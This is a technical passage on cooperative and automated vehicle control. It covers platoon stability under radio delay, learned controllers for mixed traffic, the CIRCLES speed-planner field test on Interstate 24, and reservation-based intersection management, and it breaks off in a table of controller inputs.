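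Their own simulation of a four-lane motorway reached only 3,080 vehicles an hour per lane. It included lane changes, a maximum length for each string of cars and longer gaps between strings, all of which take up space. Traffic from an on-ramp lowered capacity by up to another 13 per cent. Realistically, then, CACC might raise capacity by about 40 per cent over the standard figure if every car had the system.

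### Late and lost messages

An acceleration that arrives late describes what the car ahead was doing a moment ago. If every message is $\theta$ seconds old, the factor for the simple CACC law becomes

$$T(s) = \frac{e^{-\theta s}s^2 + K(s)}{(1+hs)\,(s^2+K(s))}, \qquad h_{\min} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\theta}{c} + \frac{k\theta^2}{c^2}}.$$

When delays are short, the second formula gives the shortest time gap that keeps the factor at or below 1. The table applies this condition to the car from the ACC example, with $k = 1$ and $c = 0.7$.

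| Age of the message | Shortest stable time gap | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.24 s | 7 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.55 s | 17 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.81 s | 24 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.37 s | 41 m |
| No message (ACC) | 1.41 s | 42 m |

Increasing the message's delay from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds more than doubles the shortest gap. At a delay of about half a second, the message has no value, and with a longer delay the car would do better to ignore it. The calculation underestimates these gaps because it assumes that engines and brakes respond instantly. Milanés and colleagues found that their cars took about 0.15 seconds to begin responding to an order to accelerate and 0.29 seconds to begin responding to an order to brake.

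Lost messages have a similar effect if the receiving car keeps using the last one it received. Suppose a car sends ten messages a second and each takes 0.02 seconds to arrive. The newest message is then up to 0.12 seconds old, and each loss adds 0.1 seconds. Four losses in a row raise the maximum age to 0.52 seconds, at which point the receiving car should switch to its own sensors. If one message in ten fails at random, such a run occurs about once every 18 minutes. Real losses tend to come in clusters, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal, which would make long runs more common than in this calculation.

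Platoons are much more sensitive to delay than the cars at Fan and colleagues' simulated intersection, where data up to 180 milliseconds late made little difference to safety. The cars at the intersection needed to know roughly where others were, whereas a car that follows 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead and copies another car's braking needs to know almost exactly when the braking began.

When the messages stop, the controller has to widen the gap to one that is safe and stable with sensors alone. At 30 m/s, going from 0.6 to 1.41 seconds adds 24 metres. A car driving 1 m/s slower than the one ahead needs 24 seconds to do this, and until then it is too close for sensor-only control.

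Widening the gaps is harder if the whole platoon loses its radio link at once. If every car opens the gap ahead of it at 1 m/s, the second car drives 1 m/s slower than the leader, the third 2 m/s slower, and the eleventh 10 m/s slower. This could itself start a stop-and-go wave. Opening the gaps more slowly avoids the sharp drop in speed but leaves the cars too close together for longer.

Road tests have covered only the milder parts of this problem. In one run by Milanés and colleagues, the driver switched from a gap of 0.6 seconds to 1.1, and the car slowed noticeably but settled at the new gap without abrupt movements. In another, a car without the system cut in and left a gap of 0.42 seconds. The car behind detected it by laser and restored the 1.1-second gap chosen for the test. Message losses were insignificant, and the researchers did not study their effect on string stability.

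*Mixed Platoon Control Strategy of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Shi, 2023) describes controllers trained in a simulator that included radio interference. Unstable links caused abrupt changes in acceleration because the information available to a car kept changing. Shi therefore added a mechanism that adjusts which other cars' data a controller uses. For passengers, a link that keeps dropping out may be worse than one that fails completely, since each switch between control laws can cause a jolt.

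### Using the vehicles behind

A rear radar measures the gap to the vehicle behind, so a car needs no radio link to use this information. Seiler and colleagues tested whether this measurement could replace the leader's broadcast. In their symmetric design, each car reacts equally strongly to errors in the gaps ahead and behind, much as if springs connected the cars.

This design also fails in long platoons if the controller does not add up past errors. Suppose a slope slows every following car by 0.1 m/s² and the controller applies 1 m/s² per metre of error. The last car can keep up only if the gap ahead of it is 0.1 metres too long. The car ahead of it needs twice that error, because the long gap behind it also slows it. With 50 followers, the first gap has to be five metres too long. It was an open question when Seiler and colleagues wrote whether adding up past errors would solve the problem.

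*Virtual Rings on Highways* proposes a radio link to a car much further back. An automated car responds to the car ahead and also to a human-driven car with a radio, about ten places behind. Information then travels in a loop, as it does on a ring road. With $V$ as the speed suited to the present gap, and leaving out speed limits, the acceleration is

$$u = \alpha\,\big(V(\text{gap}) - v\big) + \beta\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v) + \beta_B\,(v_{\text{behind}} - v).$$

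Suppose the car ahead slows down, the automated car has slowed to 22 m/s, and the distant car behind is still travelling at 25 m/s. With $\beta_B$ at 0.3 per second, the last term adds 0.9 m/s², so the automated car brakes less and its gap to the car ahead shrinks. Later, when the car behind has slowed and the automated car is speeding up, the same term reduces its acceleration. The drivers between the two cars therefore go through a smaller change in speed.

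In a simulation of 12 vehicles in which the first one braked, human drivers braked harder the further back they were. When a quarter of the vehicles had adaptive cruise control (ACC), the last vehicle slowed about as much as the first. With one automated car and one connected human driver, every following vehicle slowed less than the first. The automated car used 2 to 3 per cent less energy than with ACC when the connected car was at least five places back. The connected car saved 6 to 8 per cent when it was at least 14 places back, which would give its driver a reason to share data.

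The automated car's gap varied more than with ACC, although it stayed far from a collision in the simulation. A high value of $\beta_B$ would save more energy but could make the car brake too late. The link can also destabilise traffic. If $\Gamma$ is the factor by which the human drivers in between change a disturbance, the factor from the first vehicle to the last is

$$G = \frac{T_F\,\Gamma}{1 - T_B\,\Gamma},$$

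where $T_F$ and $T_B$ describe the automated car's response forwards and backwards. If $T_B\Gamma$ comes close to 1, the denominator almost vanishes and the loop amplifies the disturbance. The right setting therefore depends on how the drivers in between behave, which the automated car cannot observe directly. The simulation also gave all human drivers the same behaviour and had only one lane, so nobody could enter the larger gaps.

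### Learned controllers for mixed platoons

Human drivers make it difficult to apply one formula to a whole platoon. Ten vehicles, each either automated or human-driven, can line up in 1,024 different ways. In *Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoid training a controller for every order by dividing the line into groups. Each group has one leading vehicle, usually human-driven, and the automated cars directly behind it.

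Shi and colleagues use one learned policy to set the accelerations of all the automated cars in a group, based on the cars' speeds and gaps. This is central control on a very small scale, with a separate policy for each group size. The policy also receives each car's deviation from a time-gap rule, because they argue that a learned controller free to choose any gap can make traffic unstable. In their simulations, the groups damped oscillations and saved energy at various shares of automated cars in traffic. They assumed negligible communication delay, which short gaps require.

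More recent controllers also use data from behind, partly for safety. Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reward a single automated car for keeping its own speed and the speeds of its followers close to that of the car ahead. A second module then corrects any unsafe action. If $m$ is a safety margin, such as the gap beyond a required minimum, the correction ensures that

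$$\dot m \ge -\kappa\,m.$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 4 metres may shrink at no more than 2 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. Zhou and colleagues also apply this rule to the human drivers behind, so the automated car may change its speed when a follower comes too close. In simulation, this improved both the followers' safety and string stability. The protection depends on how well the car predicts human driving, which it has to learn from observation.

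In *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024), Zhou, Yan and colleagues extend the method to several automated cars, using central training and distributed execution. Each car adds a safety margin based on the uncertainty of its predictions about other vehicles. The researchers report safer platoons with little loss of performance, but they assume that every vehicle within range, including human-driven ones, transmits its position and speed.

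### How many cars have a radio

That assumption is far from current conditions. Todisco and colleagues reported in 2026 that at least two million cars had a suitable radio, about one in a hundred of the roughly 250 million cars in the European Union. If these cars are spread evenly, both cars have a radio in only about one in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring cars. The two radios must also be compatible, and the following car needs a cruise control that acts on the messages.

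A car can use CACC only when the car ahead has it too, which probably explains why capacity rose with the square of the share of cars with CACC in the 2018 simulations by Liu and colleagues. If that share is $p$, only $p^2$ of all cars both have CACC and follow another car that does. At 20 per cent that is one car in 25, and at 60 per cent about one in three.

Road operators can improve these odds without waiting for more automated cars. Liu and colleagues simulated a lane reserved for CACC cars, which groups them together, and simple transmitters in human-driven cars, which let a CACC car follow them at a short gap. The two measures raised capacity substantially when up to 60 per cent of cars had CACC. In a model of a 13-mile motorway near Sacramento, they improved traffic even when only 20 per cent of cars had CACC.

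## Interstate 24: a central speed planner for 100 cars

Few neighbouring cars have compatible radios, but almost any car can exchange data with a central computer over the mobile phone network. In November 2022 CIRCLES, a consortium led by four US universities, used this network to send target speeds to 100 cars in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) gives the test dates as 14 to 18 November. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* (2025) introduces the journal articles that report the results.

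*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a speed planner on a central server that computes a target speed for each lane and stretch of road, and a controller in each car that uses the car's stock sensors to determine how to follow that target. The planner never sets a car's acceleration, so this is distributed control with a centrally computed recommendation.

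More than 150 drivers took turns driving the test cars. They steered, kept to assigned lanes, and circled the same part of the motorway for about two hours each morning. The researchers expected the cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic. Along four miles of the route, 276 cameras on tall poles recorded the path of every vehicle, including those not in the test.

### From traffic data to a target speed

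The planner used two sources of data. INRIX, a company that sells live traffic information, supplied average speeds from vehicles on the road, and the test cars reported their own speeds and positions.

| | INRIX | Test cars |
|---|---|---|
| New data | About every 60 seconds | Every second |
| Delay | About 3 minutes | Negligible |
| Detail | Segments averaging half a mile, all lanes combined | Position and lane of each car |

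Each new INRIX update started a cycle of six steps:

1. The server combined the update with earlier INRIX data and predicted current speeds, to make up for the delay.
2. It averaged each test car's speed over the last 60 seconds and merged the results with the prediction, giving the cars' data precedence. This produced an estimate for each lane.
3. It smoothed the estimate by averaging over the road ahead.
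4. It checked each lane for a standing bottleneck, where traffic stays slow in one place.
5. If it found one, it set lower target speeds upstream, so that cars would reach the bottleneck more gradually. A learned policy designed this buffer. Elsewhere, the smoothed speed became the target.
6. It published the target speeds for the cars to download.

The smoothing in the third step creates the early warning. If $v(x)$ is the estimated speed at position $x$, the target there is

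$$v_{\text{target}}(x) = \frac{1}{w}\int_{x}^{x+w} v(y)\,dy,$$

where $w$ is the length of road included in the average. Suppose $w$ is 1 kilometre and traffic is moving at 25 m/s towards a long queue that moves at 5 m/s. The target is 21 m/s at 800 metres before the queue, 13 m/s at 400 metres, and 5 m/s at the queue itself. If the end of the queue stays where it is, a car that follows these targets never has to brake harder than 0.5 m/s².

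Old data can remove most of that warning. A wave that travels backwards at 15 km/h covers 750 metres in three minutes, almost the length of an average INRIX segment. Without the prediction step, the target in this example would begin to fall only 250 metres before the slow traffic, not much further than a 200-metre sensor can reach. Just before the next update, when the data are four minutes old, there would be no warning. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research that found INRIX data were delayed by three to five minutes, and sometimes by ten.

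Prediction can estimate where a known wave is now, but a wave that formed in the last three minutes is not yet in the INRIX data, and only a test car that has already met it can report it. If each lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour and 2 per cent of them are test cars, a test car passes a given point in each lane about every 100 seconds.

The half-mile segments are also too long to show individual waves. If waves pass a fixed point every two minutes at 15 km/h, they are 500 metres apart, so an average segment always contains at least one. The INRIX speed shows roughly how fast traffic moves through the whole segment, which helps in choosing a steady speed but not in deciding when to brake for the next wave.

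### From the target speed to an acceleration

The controller worked through the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control on 97 of the 100 cars. Most of the fleet were Nissan Rogues, whose systems did not accept external commands, so the researchers built a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise control buttons on the steering wheel.

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chose the settings. It had five inputs: the car's speed, the planner's target, the current speed setting, the current gap setting, and a yes-or-no signal for whether the radar detected a vehicle within about 80 metres. It did not receive that vehicle's distance or speed, which the factory system measured and used to keep a safe gap.

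The network could choose time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. It could set a speed from 15 mph below to 5 mph above the car's average over the last second, but only between 20 and 73 mph. In training, the reward fell when the car accelerated or braked hard, strayed from the planner's target, left too large or too small a gap, or raised fuel consumption.

Suppose a car is travelling at 36 mph, 400 metres before the queue in the earlier example, where the planner's target is 13 m/s (29 mph). The network can select any cruise-control speed from 21 to 41 mph. If it selects 30 mph and the longest gap, the circuit board "presses" the buttons until the cruise control shows those settings, and the car slows gently. If the vehicle ahead then brakes to 20 mph, the factory system slows the car further to keep the two-second gap. The car's acceleration therefore depends on the planner's target,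 the network's settings and the radar.

The 20 mph minimum limited the planner's influence in heavy congestion. If traffic was moving at 10 mph, the speed setting could slow a car only when the vehicle ahead briefly went faster than 20 mph. Otherwise the car followed that vehicle at the chosen time gap, much as any car with adaptive cruise control would.

### Why a car cannot simply drive at the target speed

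As on the ring road, a car can hold a steady speed in stop-and-go traffic only if the gap ahead is large enough. Suppose its target is 15 m/s and the vehicle ahead slows to 5 m/s for ten seconds. The gap shrinks by 100 metres, so if it was smaller than that to begin with, the car has to brake too.

Lee and colleagues point out that a car which follows the target speed until doing so becomes unsafe may brake at the same time as the vehicle ahead and about as hard, which would pass the wave on to the drivers behind.

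Small errors in the target speed also add up. The gap changes at the rate $v_{\text{ahead}} - v$, so a target that is 1 m/s too high shrinks the gap by 60 metres every minute, while one that is 1 m/s too low widens it by the same amount and encourages other drivers to cut in. Over the three minutes it takes INRIX data to arrive, either error would change the gap by 180 metres. The car therefore has to keep correcting the target with information about the vehicle ahead, as FollowerStopper did on the ring road.

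### How much the planner added in simulation

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) simulated a related controller with and without the planner. In their single-lane simulation, automated and human-driven vehicles follow a lead vehicle that repeats a drive the researchers recorded on Interstate 24. The simulated human drivers amplify waves at speeds below 18 m/s.

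This controller has more local information than the one on the Nissans, and it chooses an acceleration directly. Its inputs are:

- the car's speed, now and over the last half-second;
- the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it;
- the smallest and largest gaps allowed;
- the planner's target speed at the car's position and at 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre further on.

The automated cars do not exchange messages with each other. The planner's targets come from INRIX data for the time of the recorded drives, including the delay in that data. Fixed rules override the learned policy when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead or leaves a gap of more than 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer.

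Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy on parts of four recorded drives and tested it on six others, with 200 vehicles in the lane. The first test drive was in free-flowing traffic, and the sixth had many stop-and-go waves. The table shows the results when 4 per cent of vehicles were automated. The fuel savings are calculated from the gains in miles per gallon that the researchers reported.

| Test drive | Gain in miles per gallon, no lane changes | Fuel saved | Gain in miles per gallon, with lane changes | Fuel saved |
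|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 14.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 16.6% | 15.4% | 13.3% |

Lichtlé and colleagues summarise these results as fuel savings of over 15 per cent on drives with many waves. That holds for the sixth drive without lane changes. With lane changes, miles per gallon on that drive rose by 15.4 per cent, which means 13.3 per cent less fuel, and about 5 per cent fewer vehicles got through. On the fifth drive, lane changes roughly halved the saving. The policy was trained without lane changes, and human drivers moved into the gaps needed to absorb waves.

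Without the planner, again with 4 per cent of vehicles automated and no lane changes, the gain on the sixth drive fell from 20.0 to 16.9 per cent, and the fuel saving from 16.6 to 14.4 per cent. The car's own sensors therefore accounted for almost seven-eighths of the fuel saving, and information from further ahead for the rest. Lichtlé and colleagues report a similar pattern on the other drives.

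Even this small difference is uncertain. The researchers trained with several random starting points but do not report how much the results varied, so chance in training could account for part of the difference. They also do not state whether they retrained the policy without the planner's data. If they only removed the data from a policy that had learned to use them, the comparison would probably exaggerate the planner's value.

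The planner may have mattered more to the Nissans, because their neural network received neither the gap nor the speed of the vehicle ahead. Without a target speed, the network would have had little basis for choosing a setting, although the factory cruise control would still have kept the car from following too closely. The simulation shows what the planner adds for a car with good local information, which most of the test cars' learned controllers lacked.

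### One car with an explicit controller

The researchers also tested a controller made of written formulas instead of a neural network. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, in which a single Toyota RAV4 drove in the third of four lanes during the morning rush hour on 16 November. This car accepted acceleration commands directly, and its controller received the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed.

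The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

$$a = \min(a_{\text{safe}},\ a_{\text{target}},\ a_{\text{anticipate}}).$$

The first keeps the car slow enough to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second adjusts the car's speed towards a target. The third responds early and gently when the vehicle ahead changes speed.

For example, when the vehicle ahead brakes at a rate $b$, the third part can apply the gentlest constant braking that would still avoid a collision if that vehicle continued to a standstill:

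$$a_{\text{anticipate}} = -\frac{v^2/2}{h-s_0+v_{\text{ahead}}^2/(2b)},$$

where $h$ is the gap and $s_0$ the distance to keep when stopped. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, $s_0$ is 5 metres and the vehicle ahead brakes at 2 m/s². The controlled car brakes at only 1.2 m/s², so the driver behind it has less to react to.

The car sets its target speed in one of two modes. In planner mode, it uses the central target, within limits based on the speed of the vehicle ahead. In local mode, it estimates a speed much as the PI controller did on the ring road, but from the recent speed of the vehicle ahead instead of its own. Local mode doesn't need a mobile connection, so the controller keeps working if the connection is lost.

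The car's own sensors also lost track of the vehicle ahead several times during the experiment, which can happen on a bend or a slope, or when that vehicle is out of range. If the controller had kept using the last measured speed, the car could have become stuck at a speed below the traffic's, with a gap too large for the radar to detect the vehicle ahead again. Hayat and colleagues therefore made the controller gradually increase the assumed gap, so that the car sped up and caught up.

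The variance of vehicle speeds was 19.6 m²/s² in the 1,400 metres in front of the car and 52 per cent lower, at 9.4 m²/s², in the 400 metres behind it. The standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated car in the part studied, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

The effect faded with distance. The table compares traffic behind the car with the same 1,400 metres in front.

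| Vehicles behind the car, up to | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes all the vehicles in the rows above it, so traffic more than 600 metres back must have been considerably rougher than the averages suggest. The paper's introduction places the halving 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the table shows no reduction by that distance. If the effect of one car lasts for about 600 metres, a fleet would need at least one car every 600 metres or so in each lane to keep traffic smooth.

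This is good evidence that one car can weaken a wave on an open motorway, but it comes from a single wave. Hayat and colleagues also do not state whether the car was in planner mode or local mode at the time, so the result does not show whether the car needed information from further ahead.

### What the 100-car test measured

To estimate fuel use across the whole fleet, Lee and colleagues combined the camera recordings with a model of fuel consumption. They divided the road and the morning into boxes of 200 metres by 10 seconds and calculated the fuel used per metre travelled by all the traffic in each box. They published the resulting maps for 16 and 17 November.

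The maps show waves travelling back along the road, with higher fuel consumption inside them. Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to remove every wave. They write that the cars may have improved the traffic's fuel efficiency, but their evidence is a few episodes, and they give no overall figure for fuel saved or for any change in flow.

In one of these, on 16 November, a wave weakened as it passed two cars with active controllers, grew as it passed four cars with inactive ones, and weakened again at several active cars. In another, fuel consumption was high between 5.0 and 6.5 kilometres along the route, where all the test cars' controllers happened to be off. But a hill between 5 and 6 kilometres raises fuel consumption there regardless of the controllers.

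Congestion may also have been why the controllers were off. Hayat and colleagues explain that a close cut-in or hard braking by the vehicle ahead can switch off cruise control, and that their car had to exceed 20 mph before the controller could start. If the Nissans behaved similarly, inactive controllers would cluster in the worst traffic even if the controllers had no effect on congestion.

Comparing the two days has the same difficulty. The controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent on 17 November, and the map for the second day showed no comparably large areas of high consumption. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase in active time partly to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system and partly to more reliable delivery of traffic information. The second day therefore had more cars under automatic control and better data from the planner,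 and demand on the road may also have differed.

Lee and colleagues do not report testing the cars' controllers without the planner, so the experiment cannot isolate the planner's contribution. To choose a system, they simulated every combination of twelve vehicle controllers and two versions of the planner, and compared each with human drivers, so the simulations do not isolate the planner's contribution either.

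A fair test would switch the planner on and off at random times while the same controllers stayed active. Five mornings would probably be too few to detect the planner's effect. In the simulation by Lichtlé and colleagues, the planner reduced fuel use by about two percentage points on the drive with the most waves, with 4 per cent of vehicles automated. Its effect would probably be smaller with a smaller fleet in ordinary traffic, and differences between mornings could easily hide it.

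### How many cars must report

A central planner also needs enough cars to report traffic conditions. Čičić, Barreau and Johansson (2020), in *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles*, simulated connected cars on five kilometres of two-lane motorway. Some only reported the density of traffic around them. Others also slowed down on command, holding back the traffic behind them until the wave ahead had cleared.

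The controller has to estimate how many vehicles are in the wave. Suppose 3,000 vehicles an hour leave the wave and 3,200 arrive, so it grows. If a controlled car limits the arrivals to 2,400, the wave shrinks by 600 vehicles an hour, or ten a minute. A wave of 50 vehicles clears in five minutes. If the controller counts only 30, it schedules the car to arrive after three minutes, when 20 vehicles are still queuing.

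Where no car reports, the controller fills the gaps with a traffic model and the average inflow. Čičić and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting. With one connected car every 500 metres on average, they found the following median reductions in delay:

| Information available to the controller | Delay removed |
|---|---|
| Traffic density everywhere on the road | Close to 80% |
| Reports from all connected cars | About 72% |
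| Reports from 40% of connected cars, plus any others near congestion | About 65% |
| Reports from the same 40% only | About 60% |

At the average inflow of 3,200 vehicles an hour and a speed of 100 km/h, each kilometre of road holds 32 vehicles, so one connected car every 500 metres is about one vehicle in 16. When only 40 per cent of those connected cars report, the share falls to one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, which is within the range the CIRCLES researchers expected for their fleet. Even then, the controller removed about three-quarters as much delay as with full information.

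One simulation run shows how cars that do not report can make the estimate less accurate. A controlled car drove into a wave and reported it, and the next controlled car upstream slowed down to let the wave clear. Between these two, four connected cars that were not reporting reached the wave. The controller had no measurements from them and underestimated the width of the wave, so the slowing car failed to clear it completely.

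The researchers repeated the run, switching on the four cars' reports as the cars approached the congestion. The estimate improved and the wave disappeared. Cars in free-flowing traffic mostly send redundant data, so this rule improves the estimate without requiring every car to report all the time. However, it depends on another car finding the congestion first, so a wave that enters from further down the road goes undetected until a reporting car reaches it.

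These percentages are probably optimistic. The controller uses the same traffic model that generates the simulated traffic, its measurements contain no errors, and reports arrive without delay. The CIRCLES planner had to work with an unknown traffic pattern and INRIX data that were three minutes old.

Controlling the same cars that report speeds creates a further risk. The CIRCLES cars reported their own speeds, and the planner gave these precedence over INRIX data. If a target was too low, a car that followed it would fall behind the traffic ahead and report a low speed. The planner could then treat that as the speed of the lane and keep the target low. The INRIX data and the cruise control's gap settings would limit such an error, and Lee and colleagues do not report that it occurred. Also reporting the speed of the vehicle ahead would make the error easier to detect, but the Nissans' controllers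 did not have that information.

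## Intersections: a reservation manager against vehicles that decide for themselves

The speed planner on Interstate 24 could give every car in a lane the same target, but where two roads cross, cars that all follow the same instruction may collide. Each car in a lane can respond to the one ahead. When two cars reach a crossing from different roads at the same moment, neither is ahead, and one has to go while the other waits, even if each has the same view of the other.

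Suppose both cars use the same policy and receive the same observation. If the policy always gives the same answer to the same input, both go or both wait. If it chooses at random and goes with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one car goes is

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At the best value, $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, both cars still go a quarter of the time. Better sensors don't help as long as they give both cars the same information. To break the symmetry, as engineers call it, the cars need a fact that distinguishes them and that both know.

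Fan and colleagues simulated an intersection with no reservation manager, where half the vehicles were automated. When every automated car at the front of its lane simply went, 70 per cent of vehicles got across and 6.6 per cent were involved in collisions.

Giving way to the right determines which of two cars goes first. The rule fails when four cars arrive together, one on each road, because each has another on its right. A crossing without traffic lights therefore needs either a computer that sets the order or a rule that can rank any group of cars.

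### Reserving space and time

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, chose a computer, the intersection manager, which stands at the crossing and takes bookings from automated cars. A booking has five steps:

1. The car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its lane, the turn it intends to make, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
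2. The manager divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path over it. For each moment, it works out which tiles the car would occupy, including a safety margin.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager repeats the simulation with the car holding a constant speed instead of accelerating. If the paths still clash, it refuses the request.
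4. If a path is free, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes the acceleration the car must follow inside the crossing.
5. A car that receives a refusal slows down and tries again, usually half a second later. It may not enter without a reservation.

Suppose car A is travelling north at 20 m/s and in 5 seconds will reach the tile where its path crosses car B's. The tile is 4 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, so A needs the tile for 0.45 seconds, from 5.00 to 5.45. Car B, travelling east at the same speed, requests the tile from 5.20, and the manager refuses. B slows down and requests it from 5.60 instead, which means averaging 18.6 m/s over the 104 metres to the tile. The tile is free by then, even with a safety margin of 0.1 seconds, so the manager confirms. Neither car stops, and B is less than 3 metres from the tile when A leaves it.

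The manager breaks the symmetry by handling requests one at a time. Even if A and B sent identical requests at the same instant, it would process one first, so its replies would give the two cars different information.

The manager has central control of a very small area and needs little information. Cars do not report their positions, so the manager estimates a car's distance by multiplying its proposed arrival speed by the time left before it arrives. For a car due in 4 seconds at 10 m/s, the estimate is 40 metres. The manager uses these estimates to stop cars further back from reserving tiles that the first car in the lane needs.

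Outside the crossing, each car drives itself. Dresner and Stone rejected full central control because it would need far more computing power and could have a single point of failure. In their system, a lost message can delay a car but should not cause a collision, because no car relies on a reservation until it receives confirmation. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) describes a roadside unit with a larger role, which monitors the whole crossing and sends driving commands to between one and three cars in simulation.

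### Delays of less than a second

Dresner and Stone first compared reservations with traffic lights at a simulated crossing with one lane in each direction and no turning. At about one vehicle per second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all the lights they tried, which had fixed cycles of 10 to 50 seconds. Reservations on a grid of only four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey.

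With a single tile, the system sometimes jammed in heavy traffic. A car that slowed down while waiting for a reservation then took longer to cross, which delayed the next car further. Allowing cars to accelerate inside the crossing fixed this. In a fuller simulation, with three lanes in each direction and turning traffic, the average delay was at most 0.35 seconds.

The short delays depend on vehicles narrowly missing each other, so a breakdown in the crossing is dangerous. Dresner and Stone simulated a breakdown at a crossing with six lanes in each direction. When the manager did not react, more than 70 vehicles crashed before the pile-up slowed. When it stopped taking bookings and broadcast a warning, an average of one or two vehicles crashed. The simulation assumed that the manager would learn of the first crash immediately.

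The system also needs nearly every car to be automated. Human drivers cannot book tiles, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for them and let automated cars with a reservation cross on red. The manager has no information about where the human-driven cars are, so it blocks every tile that a driver with a green light might use, even when no one is there.

An automated car can also get stuck behind a human driver waiting at a red light. If half of all cars are automated, the third car in a queue has only a 25 per cent chance of having two automated cars ahead of it. If 95 per cent are automated, the chance is about 90 per cent. Dresner and Stone found that the system offered little advantage over ordinary lights when many drivers were human. When 5 per cent of drivers were human, it cut average delay sharply, but in light traffic those drivers waited longer than they would have at ordinary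 lights.

### Reservations without a manager

The cars can also settle the order among themselves if they share the right information. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, removed the manager and had each car broadcast a claim with its lane, turn, and times of arrival and departure. When two claims conflict, every car applies the same ranking:

- A car that has stopped at the crossing goes before one that is still moving.
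- If both are moving, the one that would leave the crossing earlier goes first.
- If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first, or failing that, the one that is not turning.
- If none of this decides the matter, the car with the lower vehicle identification number goes first.

No two cars have the same identification number, so the last rule always produces an answer, even for four cars that arrive together. A camera cannot read this number from an approaching car, so the full ranking depends on radio messages.

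In simulation, most cars crossed without slowing for others when traffic was below 0.3 vehicles per second. A four-way stop delayed each car by at least about 3 seconds, and a traffic light by about 18. The broadcast system handled about 0.7 vehicles per second, twice as many as the four-way stop. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest using a manager at busier crossings.

The manager's higher capacity may come from comparing individual tiles rather than from making decisions centrally. Two cars' claims conflict if their paths cross and their times in the crossing overlap, even if they would never occupy the same tile at once. In the example above, B would therefore have to wait until A had left the whole crossing. Cars that broadcast their claims tile by tile might achieve much of the manager's extra capacity.

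### Vehicles that behave like a traffic light

Learned controllers can work with far fewer automated cars. These cars hold back human drivers, as they did in the Bay Bridge model. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, trained automated cars at simulated crossings without lights or turning traffic. Every half second, each car chose to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The reward was the number of vehicles that left the road network, minus five points for each collision.

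The cars learned to let groups of vehicles through from each road in turn, with larger groups from the busier road, although nothing in the reward described a traffic light. Where two single-lane streams crossed, throughput reached its highest level when a third of vehicles were automated, and was then close to that of ideal signals. These signals were better than real ones because their timings were tuned to the known traffic and they had no amber phase. Where four streams met, automating 50 per cent of vehicles worked clearly better than automating 33 per cent.

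More automation did not always increase throughput. With 10 per cent of cars automated, there might be only three automated cars on the network, too few to hold back each stream when necessary. With all cars automated, about 30 had to coordinate, and Yan and Wu attribute the lower throughput to the difficulty of learning to do so.

The cars' observations are described as local, but they include more than most on-board sensors could measure. Each car receives the speeds of selected vehicles on every approach and their distances from the crossing. At a four-way crossing, this covers up to 11 vehicles, including the car itself. The selection picks out the first and last vehicle of each group led by an automated car, so it depends on which vehicles are automated. Radar cannot identify these groups, and buildings or other vehicles could hide the far end of a side road. "Local" here means close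 to the crossing, and a real car would probably need to receive some of this information in messages.

All the cars use the same network, and each car's input lists its own lane first, then the others clockwise. Two cars in matching positions therefore receive the same input. They can still act differently by chance, because the policy gives a probability for each action, or because their speeds and distances differ slightly.

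### Real intersections in Colorado Springs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied more complicated crossings in *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles*. They used SUMO to simulate intersections in Colorado Springs from the city's traffic counts, with left turns, up to 24 incoming lanes and the traffic lights switched off. Within 30 metres of the crossing, each automated car decides once a second whether to stop or go, based on 97 numbers.

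| Input | Numbers | Where a real car would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Own distance to the crossing | 1 | Position fix |
| Which parts of the crossing are occupied (ten segments for each of eight movements) | 80 | Own sensors |
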